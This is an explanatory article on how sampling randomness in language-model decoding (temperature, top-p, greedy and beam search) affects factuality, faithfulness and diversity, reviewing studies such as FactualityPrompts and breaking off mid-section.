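# Does sampling randomness make language models less factual and less faithful to their context?

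## How randomness enters text generation, and what factual and faithful mean

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and a model's vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A separate procedure, called decoding, uses those probabilities to choose one token. The program adds that token to the text and repeats both steps on the longer text until it reaches a token that marks the end. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers this way.

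Text generation usually involves some chance, so two people who ask the same chatbot the same question tend to get differently worded answers, and occasionally different facts. Several studies found that this randomness makes text more varied but less accurate, and less faithful to the documents it should draw on. More recent tests on newer models often find a small effect, and sometimes the opposite one. To judge between these findings, one has to know where the chance enters and what "accurate" and "faithful" mean, since text can be one without being the other.

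### From scores to a chosen token

Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, splits the choice of a word into two operations, a transformation of the probabilities and a draw from them. The draw is the only random step. The network first computes a score, called a logit, for each token, and tokens that fit the preceding text better get higher scores. Scores can be negative and have no fixed sum.

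The softmax function converts scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes every number positive, and then divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities total 1. As Aboulalaâ points out, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between scores matter.

Temperature is a number T that divides every score before the softmax:

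p(i) = exp(u(i) / T) / Σ exp(u(j) / T)

Here u(i) is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For example, a toy vocabulary might have three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives the middle row below.

| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
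|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

(Rounding keeps some rows from summing to exactly 1.)

Temperature changes how often lower-ranked tokens are chosen, but not the ranking itself. The least probable token is drawn about once in eleven times at temperature 1, once in sixty at 0.5, and almost once in five at 2. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1. The formula is undefined at zero, so "temperature 0" by convention means greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Even then, a commercial system's output may vary a little. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, warns in its developer reference that results at temperature 0 "will not be fully deterministic".

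At any temperature above zero, every token can still be drawn, but top-k and top-p sampling exclude the less probable ones. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, and draws from those. Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the toy example, with p at 0.9 and the temperature at 1, the first token has probability 0.67 and the second brings the total to 0.91, so top-p sampling keeps these two and drops the third. It then rescales their probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27.

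Temperature and p interact. Raising the temperature to 2 before the cut lowers the combined probability of the top two tokens to 0.81, so the third token is kept again. A developer who raises the temperature without changing p therefore also makes the cut less strict.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced top-p sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text DeGeneration* because no single k suits every position in a text. Two examples from Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) illustrate the problem. Many words, including "overcast" and "grey", can follow "The weather today was cold and", but only "Mathematica" can follow the statement that Newton's most famous work was called "Principia". A k of 40 would keep 39 wrong continuations of "Principia", and the rescaling would make each of them slightly more likely than before. A k of 1 would suit the Newton sentence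 but would always produce the same next word in the weather sentence. With a fixed p, the number of words kept depends on how the probability is spread among them.

Uniform randomness means that the sampling setting is the same at every step, whatever the sentence is about at that point. It doesn't mean that all tokens are equally likely. If the three toy scores were 8, 1 and 0, the top token would have a probability of 0.999 at temperature 1, and still 0.95 at temperature 2. Sampling is therefore less likely to pick a different token when the model strongly favors one. Much of the disagreement among researchers is about whether this protects names and dates well enough.

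Beam search, like greedy decoding, involves no randomness. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the most probable first token may not begin the most probable text. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and token B has 0.4, and the most probable continuation has probability 0.55 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and ends with a text of probability 0.33. Beam search with a width of 2 keeps both tokens, extends each, compares the probabilities of the resulting texts, and finds the one that starts with B, at 0.36. Beam search is still an approximation, because checking every possible text is infeasible.

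### Why anyone wanted randomness

Holtzman and colleagues tested whether it is a mistake to pick any token other than the one the model rates highest. They used GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model with 762 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). They gave it the openings of web documents, up to 40 tokens long, and generated 5,000 continuations of at most 200 tokens with each decoding method. They counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. They also computed perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a text lower probability. A perplexity of 12 means that the model's average uncertainty about each token equals that of a choice among 12 equally likely tokens.

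| Source of the text | Repetitive texts (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.28 | 12.38 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66 | 1.50 |
| Beam search, width 16 | 28.94 | 1.48 |
| Sampling at temperature 1, no cut | 0.22 | 22.73 |
| Sampling at temperature 0.9 | 0.66 | 10.25 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.78 | 6.88 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86 | 3.48 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 0.36 | 13.13 |

Nearly three quarters of the greedy texts ended in a loop. Beam search looped less often, though wide beams also produce shorter texts, which have less room to loop. Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase makes another more likely, and this held for most phrases they tried, including randomly sampled ones. This feedback causes the loops, and a method that always picks the most likely token cannot leave one once it starts.

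The perplexity column is evidence against the explanation that beam search missed some excellent text with an even higher probability. Human text is far less probable per token than what beam search already finds, so a better search would move further away from human writing. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this gap in probability is a property of language itself, because people avoid stating the obvious. That is plausible, but their experiments don't establish it.

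Drawing from the full distribution fails in the opposite way. The tail contains tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but have a meaningful combined probability. If ten thousand tokens each have a one-in-a-million chance, the chance of drawing one of them is 1% per step, and the chance of drawing at least one over 200 steps is about 87%. That token then becomes part of the text on which the next prediction is based. In one example, a news story about stranded whales mentioned a migrating creature named "umidauda", a word that doesn't exist. In another, a story about unicorns in the Andes turned into one about "Bolivian Cavalleros" and lunch.

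Cutting off the tail removes most of this. On a score that combines human judgements of how typical a text seems with the model's own probabilities, top-p at 0.95 reached 0.97, against 0.67 for uncut sampling. Top-k came close when k was large, scoring 0.94 at k = 640. The lasting finding is that some randomness with some truncation works better than either extreme for this sort of writing, while the evidence that top-p is better than other truncation methods is weaker.

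These measurements don't test whether a statement is true, so a fluent, varied and wholly invented news story would do well on all of them. The experiments also concern open-ended writing. For translation and summarisation, where the input determines most of the content, beam search was the usual choice at the time, and Holtzman and colleagues say that repetition is less of a problem there. The original case for randomness was therefore weakest for tasks with a source to be faithful to. GPT-2 is also old, so its 73.66% is a poor guide to how often a 2026 model would loop at temperature 0.

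### True, faithful and on topic

Aboulalaâ warns that a token's high probability "means typical, not correct". Training on text adjusts the network to make that text more probable, without checking whether it is true. Companies then train their models further on graded answers, which can make correct statements more probable, but the decoding step still uses only the probabilities. If a misconception is common enough to be the most likely continuation, greedy decoding will reproduce it every time.

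So accuracy needs a definition that doesn't depend on probability. Factuality means that a text agrees with what is true in the world. In practice, testers compare the text with a reference such as Wikipedia, so gaps or errors in the reference affect the result. Contextual faithfulness means that the text agrees with the document, knowledge or conversation the user gave the model, whether or not that source is true.

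Suppose a museum leaflet misprints the Eiffel Tower's completion year as 1899 instead of 1889, and a visitor asks a chatbot to summarise the leaflet.

- A summary with 1899 is faithful and false.
- A summary with 1889 is true and unfaithful, though the visitor may well be grateful for it.
- A summary with 1901 fails on both counts.
- A reply about the Statue of Liberty, dedicated in 1886, gets its fact right and has wandered off the topic.

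Staying on topic is the weakest of these requirements, and the 1901 summary meets it. The drift in the GPT-2 samples was mainly a failure to stay on topic, so evidence that randomness causes drift is not yet evidence that it causes false statements.

Faithfulness is harder to judge when the chatbot adds something true that is not in the leaflet, such as that the tower is made of wrought iron. Most readers would call this unfaithful in a summary, because a summary should contain only what is in the original, but in a conversation it may be just what the visitor wanted.

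The leaflet also shows that randomness can affect factuality and faithfulness differently. If the model chooses the year in a single step, it might give 1899 a probability of 0.7, because that year is in the leaflet, and 1889 a probability of 0.3, because that year is in nearly everything else it learned from. Greedy decoding would then write 1899 every time, which is always faithful and never factual. Sampling at temperature 1 would write the true year in three summaries out of ten, making the summaries more factual but less faithful on average. If the two probabilities were swapped, sampling would have the opposite effect. If the leaflet were correct, its year would be the true year, and if that year were also the most likely choice, sampling a different one would make the summary both less factual and less faithful.

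Researchers therefore can't distinguish factuality from faithfulness in an experiment whose sources are all accurate. Instead of checking claims, many experiments use a rougher measure than faithfulness, counting the words that the output and source share, usually as an F1 score.

### Two kinds of diversity

The benefit to weigh against any loss of factuality or faithfulness is diversity, which also has two meanings. It can mean variation within a single text, where new words keep appearing instead of the same ones repeating. It can also mean variation across texts that answer the same prompt, so that ten requests for a story produce ten different stories.

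A program that returned the same varied paragraph to every request would score high on variation within the text and zero on variation across texts. Greedy decoding also lacks variation across texts, because it gives the same answer each time it gets the same prompt, apart from the small irregularities that Anthropic mentions. This doesn't matter to someone who wants one reply to one question, but it makes greedy decoding unsuitable for someone who wants a choice of slogans or many attempts at a hard problem.

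Holtzman and colleagues measured repetition within single texts by their repetition rate, and estimated variation across texts with Self-BLEU. Self-BLEU scores how many of each generated text's short word sequences also appear in the other generated texts, so a lower score means more variety. Human text scored 0.31, top-p sampling at 0.95 scored 0.32, and greedy decoding scored 0.50. Beam search produced more than three times as many looping texts as top-k sampling at temperature 0.7, even though both had a Self-BLEU of 0.44. Because the texts continued different openings, some of the variety came from the openings, and the scores don't show how much ten answers to one prompt would differ.

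### Who sets the randomness now

For years, developers could set temperature and top-p on each request to a commercial model, though several current models no longer allow this. The advice on temperature assumed a trade-off. Anthropic, for example, recommended values near 0 for analytical and multiple-choice tasks and values near 1, the default, for creative ones.

At OpenAI, whether developers can control sampling depends on "reasoning effort", a setting for how much working-out the model writes before it answers. *Using GPT-5.2* says that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 accept temperature and top-p only when reasoning effort is "none", and that the older GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano return an error if a request contains either. *Using GPT-6* likewise says that developers must remove both parameters unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting, so their users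 cannot control sampling. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have one, so their users can control sampling if they turn reasoning off.

Anthropic's restriction varies by model. According to its *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 return an error for any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k, and code that sets these parameters can fail in the same way on Haiku 5.5. In August 2026, Anthropic also removed the three parameters from the standard message functions in its Python SDK.

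The evidence for the rest of the current Claude range is indirect. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that non-default sampling settings can disturb the company's text watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that lets Anthropic recognise Claude's writing. The warning applies to six older models, which are Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and the much earlier Opus 3. Newer models in the same table, including Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and the Fable series, have no such warning. The most likely reason is that they also refuse non-default settings, but that is an inference.

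Text generation can still be random when users cannot change the temperature. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a developer who had requested a temperature of 0.1 from GPT-5 nano posted an error message stating that only the default value, 1, is supported. Claude's watermark also relies on randomness. Anthropic explains that when several words would work equally well, a random number decides between them, and the watermark only changes the source of that number to a secret key combined with the last few words of the text. When only one word is right, as with "Mathematica", the watermark does not affect the choice.

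Outside researchers therefore can't compare how many errors GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 4.8 makes at temperature 0 and at temperature 1. They have to use an older commercial model, one of the OpenAI models with its reasoning switched off, or a model with downloadable weights, which they can run with any decoding method.

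## The view that randomness at every step harms factuality

In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) present the fullest case that random word choice makes text less accurate. They measured more errors with top-p sampling than with greedy decoding and attributed the difference to the "uniform randomness" of a fixed p. A survey, *Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024), repeats this explanation almost unchanged. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) include decoding randomness among nine causes that earlier work had proposed for hallucinations, or plausible false statements.

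Lee and colleagues give their reasoning in a few lines. Spelled out, it has four premises, the last of which is only implicit in their paper:

1. A fact often hangs on one or two tokens. "Barack Obama was born in 1961" becomes false if the last word changes to 1962.
2. At such a point, the model's most probable token is right more often than the alternatives.
3. A fixed sampling setting allows the same risk there as at a word where any choice would do.
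4. A wrong token stays in the text and shapes what comes after it.

If all four hold, greedy decoding should produce fewer false statements than sampling, and the difference should matter most in long texts full of names and dates.

### How small risks add up

Suppose a short biography contains 20 tokens that each carry a fact, and sampling has a 2% chance of drawing a wrong token at each of them. The probability that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or 0.67, so the biography has a 33% chance of containing at least one error. Even with a 0.5% risk per token, that chance is 10%.

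This arithmetic applies to whole texts. The share of wrong facts stays at 2% however long the biography gets, so a test that measures that share won't show the effect. If two decoding methods differ greatly on such a test, either the risk per token is large or early errors are causing later ones.

The calculation also assumes that the risk is constant, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) state these assumptions in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* before using a similar formula. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, criticize a cruder version in which every token carries the same risk, so that 100 tokens at 1% each leave only a 37% chance of a correct text. They argue that only about 5% to 10% of tokens really depend on distant context, and that the rest get easier to predict as the text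 grows. That objection mostly doesn't apply to the biography example, which counts only the tokens that carry facts.

Their point about independence does apply here. They argue that after a wrong choice at an important token, later tokens are consistent with the mistake, so errors come in clusters. The biography above has 0.4 errors on average. If errors always came in groups of four, the same average would mean that nine biographies in ten had no errors and the tenth had four. Arbuzov and colleagues combine earlier results and measure nothing new, so how strongly errors cluster in practice remains open. The 33% is best read as an illustration of how fast small risks add up.

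### Which premises hold

The claim that facts depend on single tokens is plausible for years and names. A long name may take several tokens, but most of the risk of error is in the first one or two, because they usually determine the rest.

The claim that the risk is uniform is overstated, because top-p sampling keeps fewer candidates when the model is confident, as Holtzman and colleagues intended. If the model gives 1961 a probability of 0.95, top-p at 0.9 keeps only that token, just as greedy decoding would. At the same setting, if 1961 gets 0.85 and 1962 gets 0.06, top-p keeps both because it needs both to reach 0.9, and the program writes 1962 about one time in fifteen.

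A narrower version of the premise still holds, because the sampling rule uses only the probabilities and can't distinguish a choice of wording from a choice of fact. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to "famous", "renowned" and "celebrated", any of which would be fine. If it assigns the same probabilities to 1961, 1962 and 1960, and 1961 is correct, it will give the wrong year half the time. Top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps all three options in both cases.

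How much accuracy is lost to sampling depends on how often the top token is right. If a model is well calibrated, tokens with a probability of 0.7 are right 70% of the time, and greedy decoding is right as often as the top token's probability indicates. Sampling at temperature 1 without truncation picks token i with probability p(i), and that token is right with probability p(i), so sampling is right with probability Σ p(i)². That sum can never exceed the largest p(i), so for a calibrated model, sampling a fact is never more accurate on average than greedy decoding, though the difference may be very small.

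| Probabilities of the candidates | Greedy right (%) | Sampling right (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 95 | 90.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 75 | 62.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 365 equally likely dates | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Sampling loses the most accuracy relative to greedy decoding when the model has partly learned a fact, so that one answer is clearly the most likely but the others still have a fair share of the probability. With two candidates, the loss peaks at 12.5 points, as shown in the second row. The loss is small when the model is nearly certain, and it is zero when the candidates are tied, because greedy decoding is then no better than a random guess between them.

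Li, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Smart, Not Hard*, measured how often the top token is right on reasoning problems. They fed models the reference answer token by token and recorded how the models ranked each true next token. When a small Qwen2.5 model gave its first choice a probability above 0.8, that choice matched the reference 90.7% of the time, and the second choice matched only 3.9% of the time. At low confidence, the first choice was right much less often. Harmless synonyms counted as misses, and the steps of a solution are not quite the same as facts about the world. The premise looks sound where the model is confident, but top-p sampling rarely departs from the first choice there.

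This view fails when the model has not learned the fact in training. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. Randomness explains why the answers differ, but without it the model would most likely have given the same wrong date all three times.

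Kalai and colleagues also derive a lower limit on this kind of error for base models, which are trained only to continue text. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the rate of false statements should be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a base model should get at least 20% wrong. Strictly, the limit concerns the total probability that the model puts on false statements, so it describes sampled text. But greedy decoding would still produce wrong dates when the model doesn't give the right date a higher probability than the others.

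Lee and colleagues' claim that greedy decoding makes the most of the knowledge stored in the model also has exceptions. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports cases in which a model ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate but never generated it in 1,000 attempts. In such cases, neither greedy decoding nor sampling produces an answer the model knows. In newer tests, greedy decoding can also lose its overall accuracy advantage. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct's accuracy on trivia questions was 0.63 with greedy decoding and 0.64 with a random sample. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, found that decoding settings that make outputs more probable don't reliably make them more correct.

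There is good evidence that a wrong token does lasting damage, but much of it comes from experiments without randomness. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested that year's versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions, using greedy decoding. The questions were too hard to answer in a single step, such as whether a four- or five-digit number is prime, yet both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. When the first word was wrong, the model followed it with a false justification. GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and gave its factors as 13 × 745, although in a separate conversation it answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. In these separate checks, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its false justifications and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

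So one bad token can lead to false statements that the model would otherwise avoid. But the bad token here was the one the model assigned the highest probability, and Zhang and colleagues found similar error rates at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9. Their experiment supports the fourth premise but is a clear counterexample to the second.

Sinha and colleagues tested the effect of earlier mistakes by inserting wrong totals into the models' previous output. The models were keeping a running total of numbers that they looked up one at a time in a supplied list. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even though they were scored only on whether each new update was correct. This happened in larger models too, but not in "thinking" models, which write out their working before answering. Adding up numbers is very different from recalling facts, but the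 result suggests that the fourth premise fits the models of 2022 better than current reasoning models.

### The FactualityPrompts experiment

Lee and colleagues tested their view with FactualityPrompts, a set of 16,000 prompts for a model to continue. The prompts are claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset whose annotators paraphrased or altered sentences from Wikipedia. Half are factual prompts, which Wikipedia supports, such as "One of lung cancer's symptoms is shortness of breath," and half are nonfactual prompts, which it refutes, such as "Modern Family is solely a Dutch television sitcom." The prompts average just under ten tokens, and the models continued each for up to 150 tokens.

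Much of what a model writes after such an opening is chat or opinion, so Lee and colleagues discarded questions, sentences with "I", "we" or "us", and sentences without a named entity (a person, place, date or the like). They scored the remaining sentences in two ways.

- **Named-entity error** is the share of named entities in the output that don't appear in the Wikipedia article belonging to the prompt. A partial match is enough, so "Obama" matches "Barack Hussein Obama II".
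- **Entailment ratio** is the share of outputs that follow from Wikipedia sentences in the judgement of a second language model trained for that task. A program picks out the sentences most similar to the output, one by shared words and one by meaning. An output that the sentences neither support nor contradict counts as a failure.

The test covered five models with the same design and training text, ranging from 126 million to 530 billion parameters. The results for the largest model are below. Repetition is the share of texts that end in a loop.

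| 530-billion-parameter model | Top-p 0.9, factual prompts | Greedy, factual prompts | Top-p 0.9, nonfactual prompts | Greedy, nonfactual prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named-entity error (%) | 33.3 | 20.9 | 40.5 | 28.0 |
| Entailment ratio (%) | 11.8 | 31.9 | 7.3 | 19.9 |
| Diversity | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Repetition (%) | 0.1 | 15.9 | 0.1 | 16.3 |

The model, prompts and scoring are the same for both methods, so the decoding method must cause the differences. With top-p sampling, an additional one in eight entities fails the check, and Wikipedia supports far fewer of the outputs. These differences are too large to come from a slip of 2% per fact.

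The nonfactual prompts add some support for the premise about lasting damage. Entity error is about 7 points higher after a false opening under either decoding method. The two sets of prompts aren't matched pairs, so some of that difference may come from their subjects.

The diversity score makes a single greedy text look more monotonous than it is. Lee and colleagues generated ten texts for each prompt and divided the number of distinct four-word sequences by the combined length. Greedy decoding writes the same text ten times, so its score can't rise much above 0.1 even if that text is varied. The 0.08 mostly reflects the lack of variation across texts, and the repetition figure is a better measure of how repetitive each text is.

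The gap in entity error hardly depends on the size of the model:

| Parameters | Entity error, top-p 0.9 (%) | Entity error, greedy (%) | Entailment, top-p 0.9 (%) | Entailment, greedy (%) | Repetition, greedy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 63.7 | 48.6 | 0.9 | 8.4 | 59.1 |
| 357 million | 56.7 | 43.0 | 2.0 | 14.3 | 45.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 52.4 | 39.9 | 2.9 | 12.9 | 33.1 |
| 8.3 billion | 40.6 | 28.1 | 7.1 | 22.8 | 19.4 |
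| 530 billion | 33.3 | 20.9 | 11.8 | 31.9 | 15.9 |

Larger models make fewer errors with both methods, but the gap between the methods narrows only from 15 points to 12 across a 4,000-fold increase in size. On both measures, the 8.3-billion-parameter model with greedy decoding beats the 530-billion-parameter model with top-p sampling. If these scores measure factuality accurately, switching the smaller model from top-p to greedy decoding improved factuality more than making it 64 times as large.

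The 357-million-parameter model with greedy decoding has a higher entailment ratio than the 530-billion-parameter model with top-p sampling (14.3% against 11.8%), even though nearly half of the smaller model's texts end in a loop. The smaller model probably doesn't know more about the world. More likely, it scores higher because a loop that restates something close to the prompt is easy to support from the article about the prompt. The size of the gap therefore partly depends on whether repeated statements should count.

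The outputs include both real and doubtful errors. Given the opening "San Francisco is the location of a bridge", the largest model with greedy decoding repeatedly wrote that the bridge is located in San Francisco, which is true but useless. With top-p sampling, it wrote that San Francisco "is an island surrounded by bridges", which is false and the kind of harm Lee and colleagues have in mind.

But after an opening about Michael Jordan and the Dream Team, the 1992 US Olympic basketball team, top-p sampling produced "Sophia Loren was an actress from Italy" and then advice on church branding. The sentence about Loren is true, but the entity measure would count it as an error because her name is very unlikely to appear in the article that goes with the prompt. Some of the 33.3% is therefore off-topic text, though how much is unknown.

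The measure can also miss errors, because it only checks whether an entity appears anywhere in the article. A wrong year passes if the article mentions that year in another context, which could easily happen with 1962 in the Obama example. Entailment is better suited to catching such errors, but it also rejects true statements that the selected sentences don't cover, so an entailment ratio of 11.8% doesn't mean that the other 88.2% of outputs are false.

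Lee and colleagues checked their measures against human judgments. Two crowd workers and one expert looked up 200 outputs in Wikipedia and marked each as factual if they found supporting evidence. A correlation of 1 or −1 between a measure and these labels would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean none.

| Human labels | Correlation with entailment ratio | Correlation with named-entity error |
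|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 0.81 | −0.77 |
| Majority vote of all three | 0.47 | −0.46 |

The correlations have the expected signs, since factual texts should have more entailment and fewer wrong entities. The measures agree strongly with the expert, but the expert was one of the paper's authors. Adding the two crowd workers cut the correlations by about 40%. Lee and colleagues stress that the task is demanding, so careless work by the crowd workers may fully explain the drop. Alternatively, the expert may have judged factuality by the same standard the measures use. In either case, the check shows that the scores track factuality to some degree across a mixed set of texts. It doesn't show that they are unbiased between looping texts and wandering ones, which is necessary for comparing greedy decoding with top-p sampling.

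### What greedy decoding still gets wrong

Even with greedy decoding, which involves no randomness, a fifth of the largest model's named entities did not appear in the reference article, and two thirds of its outputs lacked support. Lee and colleagues describe two notable kinds of error in these texts. In a mix-up, the model replaces a name with a similar one. For example, it attributed the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks, another American novelist who writes similar books. In a fabrication, the model invents a detail, such as that the father of the actor Samuel Witwer is a Lutheran minister.

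Lee and colleagues trace both kinds to training, in which the model learns to associate names that appear in similar contexts in different documents. The wrong name is then the most probable token, so only sampling could have produced "Nicholas Sparks", if that name had a reasonable probability.

Greedy decoding also continues a false opening with more false claims. After the prompt about *Modern Family*, an American sitcom, the largest model wrote that the show was the first Dutch television series produced in high definition, and named a Dutch broadcasting company as its producer. Sampling also produced text that built on the false premise.

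A second experiment in the same paper suggests that these associations matter at least as much as the randomness. Lee and colleagues trained the 530-billion-parameter model further on Wikipedia, with two changes to the usual procedure. They put the article's title in front of every sentence, so that a "he" or "she" always had a name to refer to, and they trained the model only on the second half of each sentence, where the factual content tends to be. Entity error with top-p sampling on factual prompts then fell from 33.3% to 18.3%, below the 20.9% that the original model had reached with greedy decoding. Only 0.1% of the texts ended in loops. (Switching to factual-nucleus sampling, their variant of top-p in which p shrinks through each sentence, brought the error down further, to 14.5%.)

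The result is harder to interpret because Wikipedia served as both the extra training text and the reference for scoring, and because putting titles in front of sentences probably helps a model stay on the subject as well as get the facts right. Entailment with top-p sampling rose only to 19.3%, well below the original model's 31.9% with greedy decoding. But measured by named entities, better training reduced error more than removing the randomness did.

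### Fewer loops, more inventions

Two years later, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *From Loops to Oops*, using a test that avoids some of these problems. They regard loops and hallucinations as behaviours a model falls back on when it runs out of knowledge. To make models run out, they wrote 95 questions that each have a short, complete list of answers, and prompted models to list 25 answers to each. The Olympic rings, for example, have five colours, so a model that has named all five still has 20 places to fill.

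They labelled each answer as correct or hallucinated the first time it appeared, and as a repetition every time after that. Repetitions therefore counted neither as correct answers nor as hallucinations. When a model had to list 25 planets of the solar system, it got credit for the eight real ones. Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno counted as hallucinations, and everything after that was repetition.

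To test the effect of randomness, Ivgi and colleagues generated five lists per question at each of several temperatures with Pythia-12B, a base model with 12 billion parameters. At higher temperatures, the model repeated itself less, hallucinated more, and gave fewer correct answers. The same happened with two smaller Pythia models, and with top-p sampling as p increased.

The rise in hallucinations is partly a product of the experiment's design. Once the correct answers run out, anything that isn't a repetition must be a false answer or a departure from the list, so a setting that breaks loops will almost inevitably produce more false answers. A user who wants five colours and stops reading there would not notice the increase. The drop in correct answers is more telling, because nothing in the task forces it. Ivgi and colleagues suggest that sampling skips some facts that the model has learned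 only weakly. If the first token of a correct answer has a probability of 0.51, greedy decoding always picks it, while sampling at temperature 1 misses it about half the time. A calibrated model loses the most accuracy from sampling on half-learned facts like this one.

Most of their other experiments used greedy decoding and also produced many hallucinations. When they replaced the subjects of questions with invented names, so that no correct answer existed, Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters gave false answers in about 15% of the places on the list, and larger ones in more than 30%. When the prompt no longer demanded 25 answers, hallucinations still rose from 2.9 per list in smaller Pythia models to 6.2 in larger ones, while repetitions fell from 16.4 to 9.7. Model size, like randomness, therefore affected the balance between repetition and hallucination.

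Lee and colleagues and Ivgi and colleagues both measured the effect of randomness on base models of their time, and randomness affects base models unusually strongly. They often get stuck in loops under greedy decoding, which sampling can break, and they seldom stop when they have nothing left to add. Ivgi and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions were more likely to end a list early. After this training, Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, often stopped or changed the subject. It therefore produced fewer facts of every kind, although the share of false ones stayed about the same.

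## The view that sampling is a minor cause of error

Most people use models that companies have trained from base models to follow instructions, and often to reason before answering. When researchers vary the temperature of these models between 0 and 1, the error rate usually changes very little. This has led to a second view, that models err mostly because of what they learned or failed to learn, and that sampling adds only a few errors to those the models would make with greedy decoding.

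*Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a paper on industrial uses of language models, argues that a lower temperature makes answers more repeatable but "cannot prevent hallucinations caused by missing, outdated, or incorrect associations" in the model. The paper does not test this claim.

### Why the effect might be small

Sampling reduces accuracy mainly on facts that the model has half-learned. The table below compares greedy decoding with sampling at temperature 1 on 100 questions. The question counts are invented. "Half-learned" here means that the model gives one answer a probability of 0.75 and another 0.25, and the more probable answer is right three times in four.

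| What the model learned | Questions | Errors, greedy | Errors, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer, with near certainty | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| A wrong answer, with near certainty | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Nothing useful | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Half-learned | 15 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| Total | 100 | 28.8 | 30.6 |

Sampling lowers accuracy by about two points here, even though half-learned facts with these probabilities are the worst case for a calibrated model choosing between two answers. No temperature setting would remove the 25 errors in the two middle rows.

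The result depends on how many facts are half-learned. If further training concentrates probability on a few tokens, fewer questions belong in the bottom row and temperature matters less, but the model isn't necessarily more accurate. For example, if a model's confidence in a wrong date rises from 60% to 99%, temperature matters less because sampling now almost never produces the right date.

Some evidence suggests that the concentration is incomplete. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinations, compares repeated answers to the same questions at five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2. As the temperature rose, the share of questions for which all the answers had the same meaning generally fell. So temperature changes the meaning of some answers as well as their wording. A change of meaning can correct an error as well as cause one, so finding out whether higher temperatures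 make more answers wrong requires counting the errors.

### Questions answered from memory

*The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Renze and Guven, 2024) tested nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 100 multiple-choice questions in subjects such as science, law and medicine. Each model worked through every question step by step, ten times at each of eleven temperatures from 0 to 1.0. No model's accuracy changed significantly with temperature. The same was true of GPT-3.5 on an exam of 1,000 questions.

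A hundred questions are too few to rule out a small effect, and most of the models did show a slight, non-significant decline. Multiple-choice questions also limit how much sampling can hurt accuracy, because an uncertain model has only a few options to choose from. Renze and Guven nonetheless recommended temperature 0 for such problems, since it made results repeatable without reducing accuracy.

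Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave newer models a harder test in *Blind Men and the Elephant*. They collected 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which published sources disagree. Some sources date Mother Teresa's birth to 26 August 1910, for example, and others to 27 August. The models had to answer from memory, without documents or a search engine. Pan and colleagues counted an answer as complete recall if it gave every verified account and nothing wrong, partial recall if it gave only some of them, and failed recall if it gave none or included a wrong one.

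For four open-weight models, they ran the whole test at temperatures 0 and 1 and kept every other setting the same.

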